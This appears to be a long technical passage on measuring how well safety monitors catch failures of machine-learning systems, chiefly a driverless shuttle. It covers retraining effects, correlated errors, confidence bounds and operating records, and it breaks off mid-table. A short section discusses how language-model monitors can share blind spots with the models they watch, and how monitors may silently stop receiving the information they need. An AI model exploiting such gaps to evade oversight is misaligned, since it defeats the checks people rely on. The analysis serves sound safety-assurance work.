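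Suppose the monitor detects a large share *p* of some hazardous failures, the easy ones, and a smaller share *q* of the hard ones. If easy failures occur at rate *E* and hard ones at rate *H*:

coverage = (*E* × *p* + *H* × *q*) ÷ (*E* + *H*)

undetected failure rate = *E* × (1 − *p*) + *H* × (1 − *q*)

Retraining changes *E* and *H*. With invented rates per million hours, and a monitor that detects 95% of easy failures and 50% of hard ones:

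| Network | Easy failures | Hard failures | Coverage | Undetected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 86% | 14 |
| Retraining removes easy failures | 20 | 20 | 72.5% | 11 |
| Retraining removes easy failures and adds hard ones | 20 | 30 | 68% | 16 |
| Retraining removes hard failures | 80 | 5 | 92% | 6.5 |

In the second row, coverage falls by 13.5 points but the shuttle becomes safer. The third network fails half as often as the original, but the monitor misses more of its failures. Developers who still assumed 86% coverage would expect seven undetected failures from it instead of 16.

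Removing failures can therefore lower coverage, but it cannot make the shuttle less safe unless retraining also adds failures. The undetected rate rises when:

increase in *H* × (1 − *q*) > decrease in *E* × (1 − *p*)

In this example, one new hard failure cancels the benefit of removing ten easy ones. Popov and Strigini state the general rule that a change to the main program is certain to help only if it corrects some failures and causes none where the program used to succeed. Their counterexample is a repair that replaces a bug whose failures the checker detects with one whose failures it misses.

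They also give a formula for the error of weighting coverage by exposure alone, which appears as a covariance:

undetected failure probability = failure probability × (1 − average coverage) − covariance

The covariance measures whether coverage tends to be high or low where the main program fails most. For the shuttle's three weather classes, it is about −48 failures per million hours, which accounts for nearly all of the 51 that the monitor misses. Retraining changes where the network fails, which changes the covariance in a direction nobody knows in advance.

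### Five checkpoints of one driving network

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a simulated car and found no earlier study of it. The monitored model was a single neural network, trained in the open-source driving simulator CARLA, that handled everything from perception to motion control. The monitor used no machine learning and had its own sensor, a simulated laser scanner (LiDAR). It estimated the relative speed of obstacles from two successive scans and braked when the car came too close to stop safely.

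The team saved the network at five stages of training (checkpoints) and kept the monitor the same. Each checkpoint drove 2,400 scenarios: 150 trips, each run at four traffic levels with four random seeds per level. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

Each run ended when the car crashed or reached its destination. The team then replayed each run with emergency braking enabled in the last two seconds before a crash, and calculated the share of crashes that the braking prevented.

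The second and fifth checkpoints were the two best drivers without the monitor:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, checkpoint 2 → 5 | Coverage, checkpoint 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, checkpoint 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Pedestrians doubled | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Vehicles doubled | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.1725 → 0.204 |
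| Both doubled | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, the fifth checkpoint crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. The crashes that the monitor prevented fell from 0.52 to 0.31 per kilometre, while those it failed to prevent rose. Removing easy failures cannot produce that rise, so the fifth checkpoint must have more often got into situations that the monitor could not handle.

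If coverage had stayed the same as at the second checkpoint, the fifth checkpoint with its monitor would have averaged 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the traffic levels. The actual average was 0.174, so assuming unchanged coverage understated the crash rate by 39%. The developers would also have expected a crash rate 31% lower than the second checkpoint's, when it was 13% higher.

More training did not always lower coverage. Between the first and second checkpoints, crashes without the monitor almost halved in the lightest traffic, while coverage stayed at 76%. The fifth checkpoint with its monitor was safer than the first at every traffic level, despite its lower coverage. From the first checkpoint to the fifth, the false-alarm rate doubled from 0.4% to 0.8% at the two levels with more vehicles but hardly changed at the other two.

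The fall in coverage is better established than the rise in crashes. Each checkpoint had 600 runs per traffic level. Even if every run had ended in a crash, chance could explain an 18% rise in crashes but not a 15-point fall in coverage. The rise is more convincing because it appears at all four traffic levels, but in the lightest traffic it is small enough to come from rounding in the published figures.

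Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of its frequency. Even the fifth checkpoint crashed every two to three and a half kilometres, so the car was far less mature than any on public roads. The experiment also left out crashes that the monitor causes, which training could make more common. A network might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that make the monitor brake dangerously. The team recommends repeating the experiment with better-trained networks and several training runs. No direct replication seems to have appeared.

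### New failures after retraining

Evidence from other systems supports parts of the explanation. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) retrained a network that classifies computer communication sessions as clean or as attacks. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously classified correctly, which they call regression faults. The retrained network made about 1,700 errors, so nearly half of them were new. Testing a monitor only on the old network's errors would have left out these new ones.

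Bloomfield and colleagues did not measure how a monitor handled the new errors, but they point out that a camera network may have been compensating for a weakness in a laser channel. If retraining ends that compensation, both channels can fail together even though the network's average performance has improved.

Training with the monitor on may also shift failures to kinds the monitor cannot prevent. *ShieldNN* (2020) describes a filter that corrects a driving network's commands to keep the car away from obstacles. The filter does not protect against hitting the kerb, and networks trained with it on hit the kerb more often than those trained with it off.

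*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) retrains a controller on the states in which its monitor reports a violation. This is a sensible repair, but it targets failures the monitor already detects, so developers who use it should expect coverage to fall. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether using alerts in training would make the loss worse. Where possible, developers should also train on failures the monitor missed, as in the last row of the first table.

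### Common causes and correlated errors

Terrosi and colleagues' monitor had its own sensor and was not trained on data, yet its coverage still depended on the network. Coverage depends on the network even more when the monitor and network share a sensor, training data or a design, because one cause can then make both fail.

Separate sensors remove only some common causes of failure. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues against combining cameras, radar and laser scanners in a single channel, because mud on one lens could then corrupt the combined picture. It favours separate channels that can each drive the car alone. Separate channels protect against mud on the camera, but fog can weaken both a camera and a laser scanner. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) classify camera, laser scanner and radar faults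 by cause and find that earlier work hardly considered combined faults. Their software can inject 94 kinds of sensor fault at four levels of severity, so the shuttle's developers could use it to degrade camera images and laser scans together.

Shared mechanisms also include the route an alarm takes. In 2005, an Airbus A340 lost power in two engines because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) explains that a separate computer was checking for low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of those computers had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps, yet the system still treated it as healthy.

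*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) shows that developers have a strong incentive to claim that their networks fail independently. Showing directly, at 95% confidence, that two networks fail together less than once in a million inputs takes about three million inputs without a joint failure. If the networks fail independently, it is enough to show that each fails less than once in a thousand inputs, which by the paper's formula takes about 3,700 inputs per network.

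They tested the assumption by training pairs of networks on the same image-recognition task. Even with separate training data, different architectures and different starting weights, the correlation between errors was close to 0.60, where independence would give zero. If a network and a learned monitor each miss a share *m* of people, and their misses have correlation *r*, then:

coverage = (1 − *r*) × (1 − *m*)

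With *m* at 1%, coverage is 99% if the misses are independent, but only 40% if their correlation is 0.60. In 10,000 encounters, each component would miss 100 people. Both would miss the same person in one encounter if the misses were independent, and in about 60 if the correlation were 0.60. The shuttle's developers can make the same comparison by running both components on labelled recordings and counting the people both miss.

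The 0.60 comes from small academic tasks such as recognising handwritten characters, so it is unsuitable for direct use in a safety file. Gottschalk and colleagues could reduce the average correlation to zero with a special training objective, but this made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of the same three-dimensional digits worked better, though the networks were still far from independent.

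When one language model monitors another, upgrading both could reduce coverage even if each makes fewer errors, because their errors may become more similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more often on wrong answers if they had the same developer or architecture, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

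Buying the monitor from another developer may not make its errors independent of the monitored model's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from three developers on 568 forecasting questions, and gives overlapping training data as one likely reason. Forecasting questions exaggerate this dependence, however, because an event nobody could have predicted gives every forecaster an error in the same direction.

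### Arguing that a simple monitor is perfect

Littlewood and Rushby propose a way to avoid estimating the correlation. If a monitor is simple enough, developers may be able to argue that it probably has no faults at all. The rate of undetected failures is then at most:

*M* + *F* × *P*

*F* is the main system's hazardous failure rate, *P* is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and *M* is the rate of failures from mechanisms that the two share. The bound is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every failure. *F* and *P* can be multiplied because whether the monitor has a fault is independent of when the main system will fail. With *F* at 100 per million hours and *P* at one in a thousand, the product is only 0.1 per million hours. If a shared power supply caused two more failures per million hours, those failures would make up almost all of the total.

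This argument is attractive for a network that changes often, since retraining does not change *P*. But "perfect" here means the monitor never misses a violation of the property it checks, and that property may be a poor guide to danger. Littlewood and Rushby accept that the property's accuracy as a guide varies between situations, so developers have to measure it as a reliability. A check that the shuttle stays below a speed limit might qualify as perfect, but the laser comparison cannot qualify on the same grounds because it depends on whether the laser detects the person.

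Their example of a misleading property is American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast, so the monitor worked as specified and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays. A retrained network that steers or brakes more sharply could violate a monitor's assumptions in the same way.

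### What to do after each retraining

The developers should first confirm that the monitor still receives the information it needs. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) examines 18 cases from software frameworks for language models in which a monitor remained in place but the relevant information did not reach it or affect its decision. The test was to send a known marker through the software and look for it at the other end. The shuttle's developers could insert a known case of a missed person into the new software and check that the monitor stops the vehicle. They should repeat this check whenever the surrounding software changes, even if the network does not.

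The developers should then run the new network and the monitor together on the old labelled recordings and on fresh ones. If the network drives the vehicle, as in Terrosi and colleagues' car, the new version will act differently from the old one, so they must record new runs in the same scenarios and replay those with the monitor.

Next, they should match the two networks' hazardous failures case by case. Suppose the old network misses 200 people in the shuttle's path and the new one misses 120:

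| Group of misses | Misses | Detected | Undetected | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by retraining | 120 | 96 | 24 | 80% |
| Made by both networks | 80 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| New after retraining | 40 | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| All misses by the old network | 200 | 136 | 64 | 68% |
| All misses by the new network | 120 | 56 | 64 | 47% |

The new network makes 40% fewer hazardous errors, but the number that get past the monitor is still 64. Retraining fixed 24 misses that the monitor had not detected and introduced 24 new ones that it also does not detect. Developers can find where the new misses come from by making the same comparison within each class of failure, such as low light or wheelchair users. They can reweight their existing coverage figures if only the mix of classes has changed, but they need a new estimate for any class in which coverage has changed.

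Some of the old evidence remains usable:

| Evidence | Can the developers reuse it? |
|---|---|
| Self-test coverage of the monitor's electronics | Yes, if the monitor's hardware and self-tests are unchanged |
| Share of hours spent in each scenario class | Yes, if the route and driving behaviour are unchanged |
| Labelled recordings | Yes, unless they have entered the training data |
| Alarms from a monitor that reads only the camera images | Yes, but recount which alarms coincide with failures |
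| Alarms from a monitor that reads the network's outputs or activations | No, run the monitor again |
| Effects of injected hardware faults on the network | No, repeat the injections, because the weights have changed |
| Overall coverage and false alarm rate | No, calculate them again |

A developer who needs a coverage figure between full tests could claim only the lowest coverage found in any class. In the example of easy and hard failures, that would be 50%. This figure remains valid however retraining changes the mix, unless retraining creates a kind of failure that the monitor detects even less often, so developers still have to look for new kinds.

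Developers should decide whether to release the new network based on the accident rate of the network and monitor together, including accidents from false alarms. Lower coverage is acceptable if that rate has fallen. If the rate has risen, they can keep the old network in service while they improve the monitor or retrain on the failures it missed.

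## Calculating confidence bounds and allowing for unseen kinds of failure

Each retraining also leaves the developers with a small sample. In the last example, the monitor detected 56 of the new network's 120 hazardous misses, or 47%. A monitor with a true coverage of 39% would detect at least that many in about one in 20 such tests, so 39% is the highest coverage the developers can claim with 95% confidence. This figure is called a lower confidence bound.

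### Samples with few undetected failures

The bound is easiest to calculate when the monitor has detected every failure in the sample. If its coverage is *c* and the failures are independent, the probability that it detects all *n* of them is *c*ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 0.05, so that a monitor with coverage of *c* or less would rarely pass the test. Taking logarithms gives:

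*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln *c*

For 90% coverage, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.1054, or 28.4, so the developers need 29 failures. If the monitor fails to detect one, they must also count the ways in which that could happen:

*c*ⁿ + *n* × (1 − *c*) × *c*ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The table gives the smallest samples that are enough for three levels of coverage:

| Coverage to show with 95% confidence | None undetected | One undetected | Two undetected |
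|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The developers have to choose a column before the test. Suppose they plan for 299 failures, find one undetected, and then extend the sample to 473. A monitor with exactly 99% coverage then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

### Why a better network gives a weaker coverage claim

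At one hazardous failure per 10,000 hours, observing 299 failures takes about three million hours of driving. If retraining makes the network ten times as reliable, it takes 30 million hours. In a fixed trial of 300,000 hours, the old network would fail about 30 times and the new one about three times. If the monitor detected every failure, the developers could claim 90% coverage with the old network but only 37% with the new one.

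Both trials give equally good evidence about accidents, because each ran for 300,000 hours with no undetected failure. When no failures are observed, the 95% upper bound on the hourly rate is about 3 divided by the hours observed (the 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded). This bounds the rate of undetected failures at ten per million hours for either network. A team with a very good network should report this bound beside its low coverage bound.

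*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) gives figures that fit the same rule. To rely on a record of successful use, a developer would need three million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, all in similar operating environments. Braband and Schäbe observe that this many hours are hard to accumulate in practice and conclude that assessors have to analyse the model itself.

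### Failures that are not independent

Suppose the shuttle's sample contains 3,000 camera frames in which the network missed someone, from 100 encounters of 30 frames each. Frames from one encounter are nearly alike, so if the monitor detects the miss in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with this formula:

effective sample size = number of frames ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

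Here *m* is the number of frames per encounter and *r* is the correlation between detection results within an encounter. If *r* is 0, all 3,000 frames count separately, and if *r* is 1, each encounter counts once. If *r* is 0.8, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.8, or 24.2, so the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 124 independent ones. If the monitor detected every miss, the coverage bound then falls from 99.9% to 97.6%.

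A perfect record provides no way to estimate *r*, because the results do not vary. Counting encounters is safer. It gives a bound of 97.0% here, and encounters are the unit needed for the shuttle. Encounters can be correlated too. If the 100 encounters came from ten mornings, ten per morning, with a correlation of 0.1 between encounters on the same morning, they are equivalent to about 53 independent ones, and the bound falls to 94%.

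Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens when nobody knows how strong the dependence is. They consider software that acts only on demand, such as a nuclear plant's protection system. A monitor fits this description if each hazardous failure of the network counts as a demand. In their model, *x* is the chance of failing on a demand and *s* is the chance that one failure follows another:

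probability of *n* successes = (1 − *x*) × [1 − (1 − *s*) × *x* ÷ (1 − *x*)]ⁿ⁻¹

If demands are independent, a monitor with 90% coverage (*x* = 0.1) has a 4.7% chance of detecting 29 failures in a row. If *s* is 0.8, the chance is 48%, and the developers would need 130 detections in a row instead of 29 to claim 90% coverage. If *s* is 1, the chance of detecting every failure stays at 90% however many failures they collect.

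Salako and Zhao then consider an assessor who gives positive dependence a 5% probability and otherwise makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that. As successful tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence in the software rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, because easy tests or a faulty check that misses errors eventually seem a likelier explanation for the unbroken success than good software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) likewise finds that assuming independence is harmless in short tests but increasingly optimistic in long ones.

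The fall to zero happens only if the assessor cannot rule out total dependence. The shuttle's developers can do much to rule it out by sampling failures from many days, streets and seasons, which would be more useful than adding frames from the same ones.

### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

A sample can also suggest how many future failures will be of kinds nobody has seen. Suppose the developers sort 200 hazardous failures into kinds, such as "wheelchair user behind a parked car", and find that 18 kinds occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which ecologists use for undiscovered species, is:

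share of future failures in unseen kinds ≈ kinds seen once ÷ failures observed

The result is 18/200, or 9%. This works because, if we set aside one of the 200 failures at random, there is a 9% chance that none of the other 199 is of the same kind. The next failure on the road is compared with 200 earlier failures instead of 199, so the chance that it is of a new kind is also about 9%.

*STADS* (2018) applies this reasoning to fuzzing, which tests a program with many generated inputs. It treats program behaviours as species and measures residual risk by the probability that the next input reveals a new behaviour.

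Now suppose the developers improve the monitor for the kinds they have seen and measure 97% coverage on fresh examples of them. With *d* as the unknown coverage of unseen kinds, the formula for the circuit board's unlisted failure modes gives:

overall coverage = 0.91 × 97% + 0.09 × *d*

Overall coverage is therefore 88% if the monitor detects none of the unseen kinds and 97% if it detects nearly all of them. A laser comparison could be near the top of this range, and a monitor the developers fitted to the 200 known failures could be near the bottom.

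The correction for unseen kinds of failure is unnecessary if the developers finished the monitor before they saw the failures and the failures are a random sample from operation. Rare kinds then appear in the sample, on average, in proportion to how often they occur in operation, and the ordinary confidence bound already allows for the kinds the sample misses. The correction matters when the developers tuned the monitor on the sample or tested it separately on each kind of failure.

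The 9% is itself uncertain. With *f*₁ kinds seen once and *f*₂ seen twice among *n* failures, its standard error is approximately:

√[*f*₁ × (1 − *f*₁ ÷ *n*) + 2 × *f*₂] ÷ *n*

If ten kinds of failure each occurred twice, the standard error of the unseen share is three percentage points, so the share could plausibly be from 3% to 15%. At 15%, the lower end of the coverage range falls from 88% to 82%.

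A more serious weakness is that the result depends on how the developers sort the failures. If they use only "dark", "fog" and "other", every kind will occur many times and the estimated unseen share will be zero. If they also record clothing, the angle of the sun and the street, every failure may be unique, which would make the estimate 100%.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show this with data from wearable motion sensors. They estimate how much of a system's operation falls in states with fewer than a chosen number of examples. In 1,533 recordings from two people, they distinguished 14 states by activity alone, 44 after adding the sensor's tilt, and 78 after adding the intensity of movement. The share of operation in thinly sampled states grew each time. With still finer states in another set of recordings, about 95% of operation was in states with fewer than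 five examples. The figure was the same for diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions.

They take this agreement as evidence of a general property of machine learning. That conclusion seems too strong, since a different choice of tilt bins or diagnosis codes would have changed either figure. They also calculated these results from observed proportions, which assign zero probability to states that never occurred. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the total probability of such states the missing probability mass, which includes the probability of any unseen kind of failure.

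For coverage, a defensible rule is to count two failures as the same kind if the monitor is about equally likely to detect either. The developers should write the rule down before sorting and have two people apply it separately. If one person finds 18 kinds that occur once and the other finds 40, the unseen share is between 9% and 20%, and the safety file should give both figures.

### Capture-recapture with two detectors

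Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Developers can estimate the number of failures in unlabelled recordings in the same way, using two detectors:

total failures ≈ found by the first × found by the second ÷ found by both

Suppose the monitor finds 120 hazardous failures, people reviewing the video find 100, and 80 are on both lists. The monitor found 80% of the failures the reviewers found. If its coverage of all failures is also 80%, the total is 120/0.8, or 150. The two lists contain 140 different failures, so about ten are on neither.

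This assumes that a failure the reviewers found is no easier for the monitor to detect than one they overlooked. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why such assumptions tend to fail, using separately written versions of a program as an example. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too. This can happen even if the teams that wrote the two versions never spoke to each other.

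The effect can be large. Imagine 200 failures, half of them easy and half hard. The monitor and the reviewers each find 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, independently within each group:

| | True value | Capture-recapture estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total failures | 200 | 142 |
| Failures found by neither | 65 | 7 |
| Monitor's coverage | 55% | 77% |

Each detector finds 110 failures, and 85 are on both lists. The overlap is large only because both detectors found the easy failures, but it makes the search look almost complete. The undercount is worse when there are failures that neither detector can find, because those failures are on neither list.

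Developers could remove this error by making separate estimates for easy and hard conditions, if they knew which conditions were which. They can also choose a second detector that works on a different principle, such as pressure sensors in a test road, which detect people in any light. However, if the two detectors specialise in different failures, they detect too few of the same ones, and the method overestimates the total number of failures.

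A related formula, which Pal and colleagues mention as Chao's lower bound, estimates the number of unseen kinds from a single list as *f*₁² ÷ (2 × *f*₂). With 18 kinds seen once (*f*₁) and ten seen twice (*f*₂), the estimate is at least 16 missing kinds. This is useful for planning further tests but not for calculating coverage, which depends on how often the missing kinds occur.

### Testing whether the list is complete

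The coupon collector's problem is to work out how many packets a person must buy to complete a set of cards. With 20 equally common cards, the average is 20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20), or 72 packets. When some cards are rarer, they determine the answer, because a card in 1% of packets takes 100 packets to find on average, however common the others are.

Gleirscher and colleagues use this problem to decide how many randomly drawn obstacle images are enough to test the freight train's detector. They repeat the draws many times to estimate how common each known class is. They then add an imaginary class that the network misses, assume a probability for it, and calculate how many images would almost certainly include an example. If they draw that many and none appears, they conclude that the original list is complete. This rules out only a missing class at least as common as the imaginary one.

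Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) develop the approach further in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, with a statistical test that gives both a residual error probability and an upper confidence limit. They argue that a test must account for the network's internal structure to justify the claim that it exercised the whole network. But the classes describe how the network processes images, and a monitor with a different sensor may do well on some members of a class and badly on others.

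The shuttle's developers could use a simpler version. They would fix their list of failure kinds, then collect new failures and check whether each one fits the list. If 299 independent failures all fit, then with 95% confidence, unlisted kinds make up less than 1% of failures. The calculation is the same as for 299 detections in a row, and the 1% limit applies to all unlisted kinds combined, not just the most common one. If the monitor's coverage of listed kinds is 97%, its overall coverage is then at least 96%, ignoring the uncertainty in the 97%.

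### Prior beliefs and how to make them conservative

A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, the probability assigned to each possible coverage before the test, and updates it with the results. A prior that treats every coverage from 0 to 100% as equally likely has the same effect as one extra detection, so the test needs 298 failures instead of 299. BMW's estimate of (failures + 1) ÷ (trials + 2) comes from the same prior.

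A more optimistic prior can reduce the testing needed much further, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of software that must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. If the developers can test it for only 1,000 hours, they essentially need to believe before testing that it meets this requirement.

Past success is a weak basis for such a belief. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next project a success probability of (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) after *n* successes in *n* earlier projects. A supplier whose last eight monitors all reached 99% coverage would therefore have a 90% chance of reaching it again, but only if the ninth project resembled the others.

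*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a way to limit the influence of unjustified beliefs. The expert states only what the evidence supports, and the analyst searches among the priors that fit this statement for the one that gives the worst result.

For example, if an expert is 95% confident that the monitor's coverage is at least 99% and says nothing more, the worst prior consistent with that claim puts 95% of the probability on a coverage of exactly 99% and the other 5% on a coverage of zero. The monitor's chance of detecting the next failure is then 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, which is lower than the expert's 99% bound.

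Suppose the monitor then detects 29 failures in a row. The prior that is worst for a claim of 90% coverage now puts the doubtful 5% just below 90%, since a monitor with zero coverage could not have passed. The calculation is:

confidence in 90% coverage = 0.95 × 0.99²⁹ ÷ (0.95 × 0.99²⁹ + 0.05 × 0.9²⁹) = 99.7%

Confidence in 99% coverage, however, remains at 95% after 29 detections or 29,000. The worst-case prior puts the remaining 5% of the probability on coverage just below 99%, and no amount of testing can distinguish 98.9999% from 99%. An expert who could rule out such an artificial prior would gain confidence from the tests. The method is therefore most useful for checking how much of the final confidence came from beliefs that nobody has defended.

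### Checking the assumptions

All these calculations assume that future failures will resemble past ones. The developers can test this by dividing their records by date. If 14 kinds occur exactly once among the first 100 failures, about 14 of the next 100 failures should be of kinds not seen in the first 100. If 35 are, then the route, the weather or the way failures are sorted has probably changed, and the earlier estimate no longer applies.

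A hidden common cause is harder to find, because a sample may contain no example of it. In a sample collected from May to September, the monitor might detect all 299 failures, then miss nearly all failures in January, when road salt covers the laser's window. For each shared cause they can think of, such as salt, a software update or a power supply, the developers should count how many separate times it was present in the sample. If the count is zero, the bound does not apply to operation when that cause is present.

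Gottschalk and colleagues' correlated networks suggest that the same caution applies to redundant detectors. Gleirscher and colleagues combine three modules, each containing two obstacle detectors that miss 4% of obstacles. If all six detectors miss independently, and obstacles or degraded images occur twice a day, the train overlooks an obstacle 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, which is below the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷. But if all six missed one obstacle in 830,000 for the same reason, those misses alone would reach the tolerable rate. Ruling this out directly would require about 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss.

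Gleirscher and colleagues propose to test whether detectors are independent by comparing which pixels were essential to each one's decision. This could reveal two detectors that reach their decisions in similar ways. It cannot rule out obstacles that are difficult to detect with any camera, although the team expects the detectors to recognise severe weather and stop the train.

### The limits of testing, and replies to them

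None of these methods comes close to demonstrating the most demanding safety targets. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer has no prior knowledge and a program runs for *t* hours without failure, it has only an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failure. An even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take for a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

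They also argue that redundancy does not solve this problem. Suppose two versions of a program each fail once per 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, they fail together about once in ten billion hours. Even if the true rate of joint failures is a thousand times higher, 100 years of testing will most likely reveal none. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Although experiments can refute independence in unreliable programs, they cannot confirm it in extremely reliable ones.

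Werling and colleagues take the opposite view of redundancy. They calculate that voting among three sensors reduces the evidence needed by a factor of about 100, and they state their assumption of independence explicitly so that they can examine it. This approach is reasonable when engineers can identify and measure the shared causes of failure, but Butler and Finelli's objection still applies to the causes they haven't identified.

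Dividing the problem into a failure rate and a coverage figure does not by itself reduce the driving the shuttle needs. Suppose the target is one undetected failure per 100 million hours. If the network fails once in 10,000 hours, the monitor needs 99.99% coverage, which takes about 30,000 failures to demonstrate. Collecting them on the road would take 300 million hours, the same as testing the network and monitor together.

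The division helps only if the developers can obtain failures faster than they occur on the road. Butler and Finelli allow for this in principle, since a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same mission target. A monitor is closer to this case than a flight controller is. Replaying 30,000 recorded encounters of ten seconds each takes 83 hours on one computer. It would be harder to obtain 30,000 independent failures that resemble real ones, which the developers would still need.

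*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that Part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at SIL 4, although Part 7 recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), published two decades after their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who had taken a fixed limit from the earlier work, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They also rejected the argument that, because nobody can demonstrate one failure in a billion hours, regulators may certify systems without trying to quantify the risk. They want assessors to acknowledge when the evidence supports only limited confidence.

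Cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the check that decides whether each test passed are correct, rather than whether there are enough tests. If the shuttle's labellers and its monitor both overlook the same 1% of hazardous failures, those failures never enter the sample. The monitor could detect all 30,000 failures in the test, giving a calculated bound of 99.99%, even though its true coverage is at most 99%.

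## Estimating coverage from records of operation

The shuttle's own service is the best source of failure data because the failures are real and occur at their real frequencies, so the developers need no simulator or scenario weights. But operating records have a serious gap, because nobody has a reason to save the recording when the network misses a person, the monitor stays silent and the person steps back in time. These misses belong in the denominator of coverage, but their number is unknown.

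### What each kind of record leaves out

Records of alarms are the easiest to collect. Reviewers can watch each recording and judge whether the network made a hazardous error, but they will find only failures that the monitor detected.

Interventions by a safety driver reveal some failures that the monitor missed. However, a careful driver often brakes before the monitor's deadline, so nobody learns whether the monitor would have raised the alarm in time.

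Collisions, complaints and police reports are valuable because they come from outside the system, but they are rare and mostly involve harm or a near miss. TRL's *Safety Monitoring Framework*, a scheme for automated vehicles in service, relies mainly on identifying unsafe events and then collecting data about them. This approach leaves out failures that the monitor misses and nobody notices.

In silent trial running, also called shadow mode, the network and monitor process live data but control nothing, while a human or an older system drives. Hospitals test AI in the same way. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* notes that the data then reflect the mix of cases in actual use. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers hid an AI system's findings from the radiologists,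 reviewed them afterwards and used the results in preparing a safety case. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a review that found widely varying terms and reporting for such trials, and no formal guidance for healthcare.

Each time the shuttle's driver brakes for someone the network has not marked, the developers have a possible miss to review. But the driver's habits determine which situations arise during a silent trial. If the network were in control, it might approach a crossing faster and fail in ways that the trial never produces.

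Developers can also search the recordings later with better sensors or a larger offline model. An offline model has no deadline and can use later images, so if a person is plainly visible at two metres, it can trace them back to six metres, where the network missed them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes "Critic" models that search driving logs for problematic scenarios. Offline models have blind spots too, especially if they share training data with the network.

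### Why reviewing only alarms inflates coverage

Suppose the shuttle has 100,000 encounters with pedestrians and the monitor raises an alarm in 200 of them. Reviewers check all 200 and confirm a hazardous failure in 90. If they count only these failures, coverage appears to be 100%. If three complaints lead them to three more failures that the monitor missed, coverage appears to be 90/93, or 97%. Neither figure is a reliable estimate, because reviewers looked for failures almost only where the monitor had raised an alarm.

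Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors often perform a biopsy only on patients whose screening test was positive, so they seldom learn which negative results were wrong. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found |
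|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
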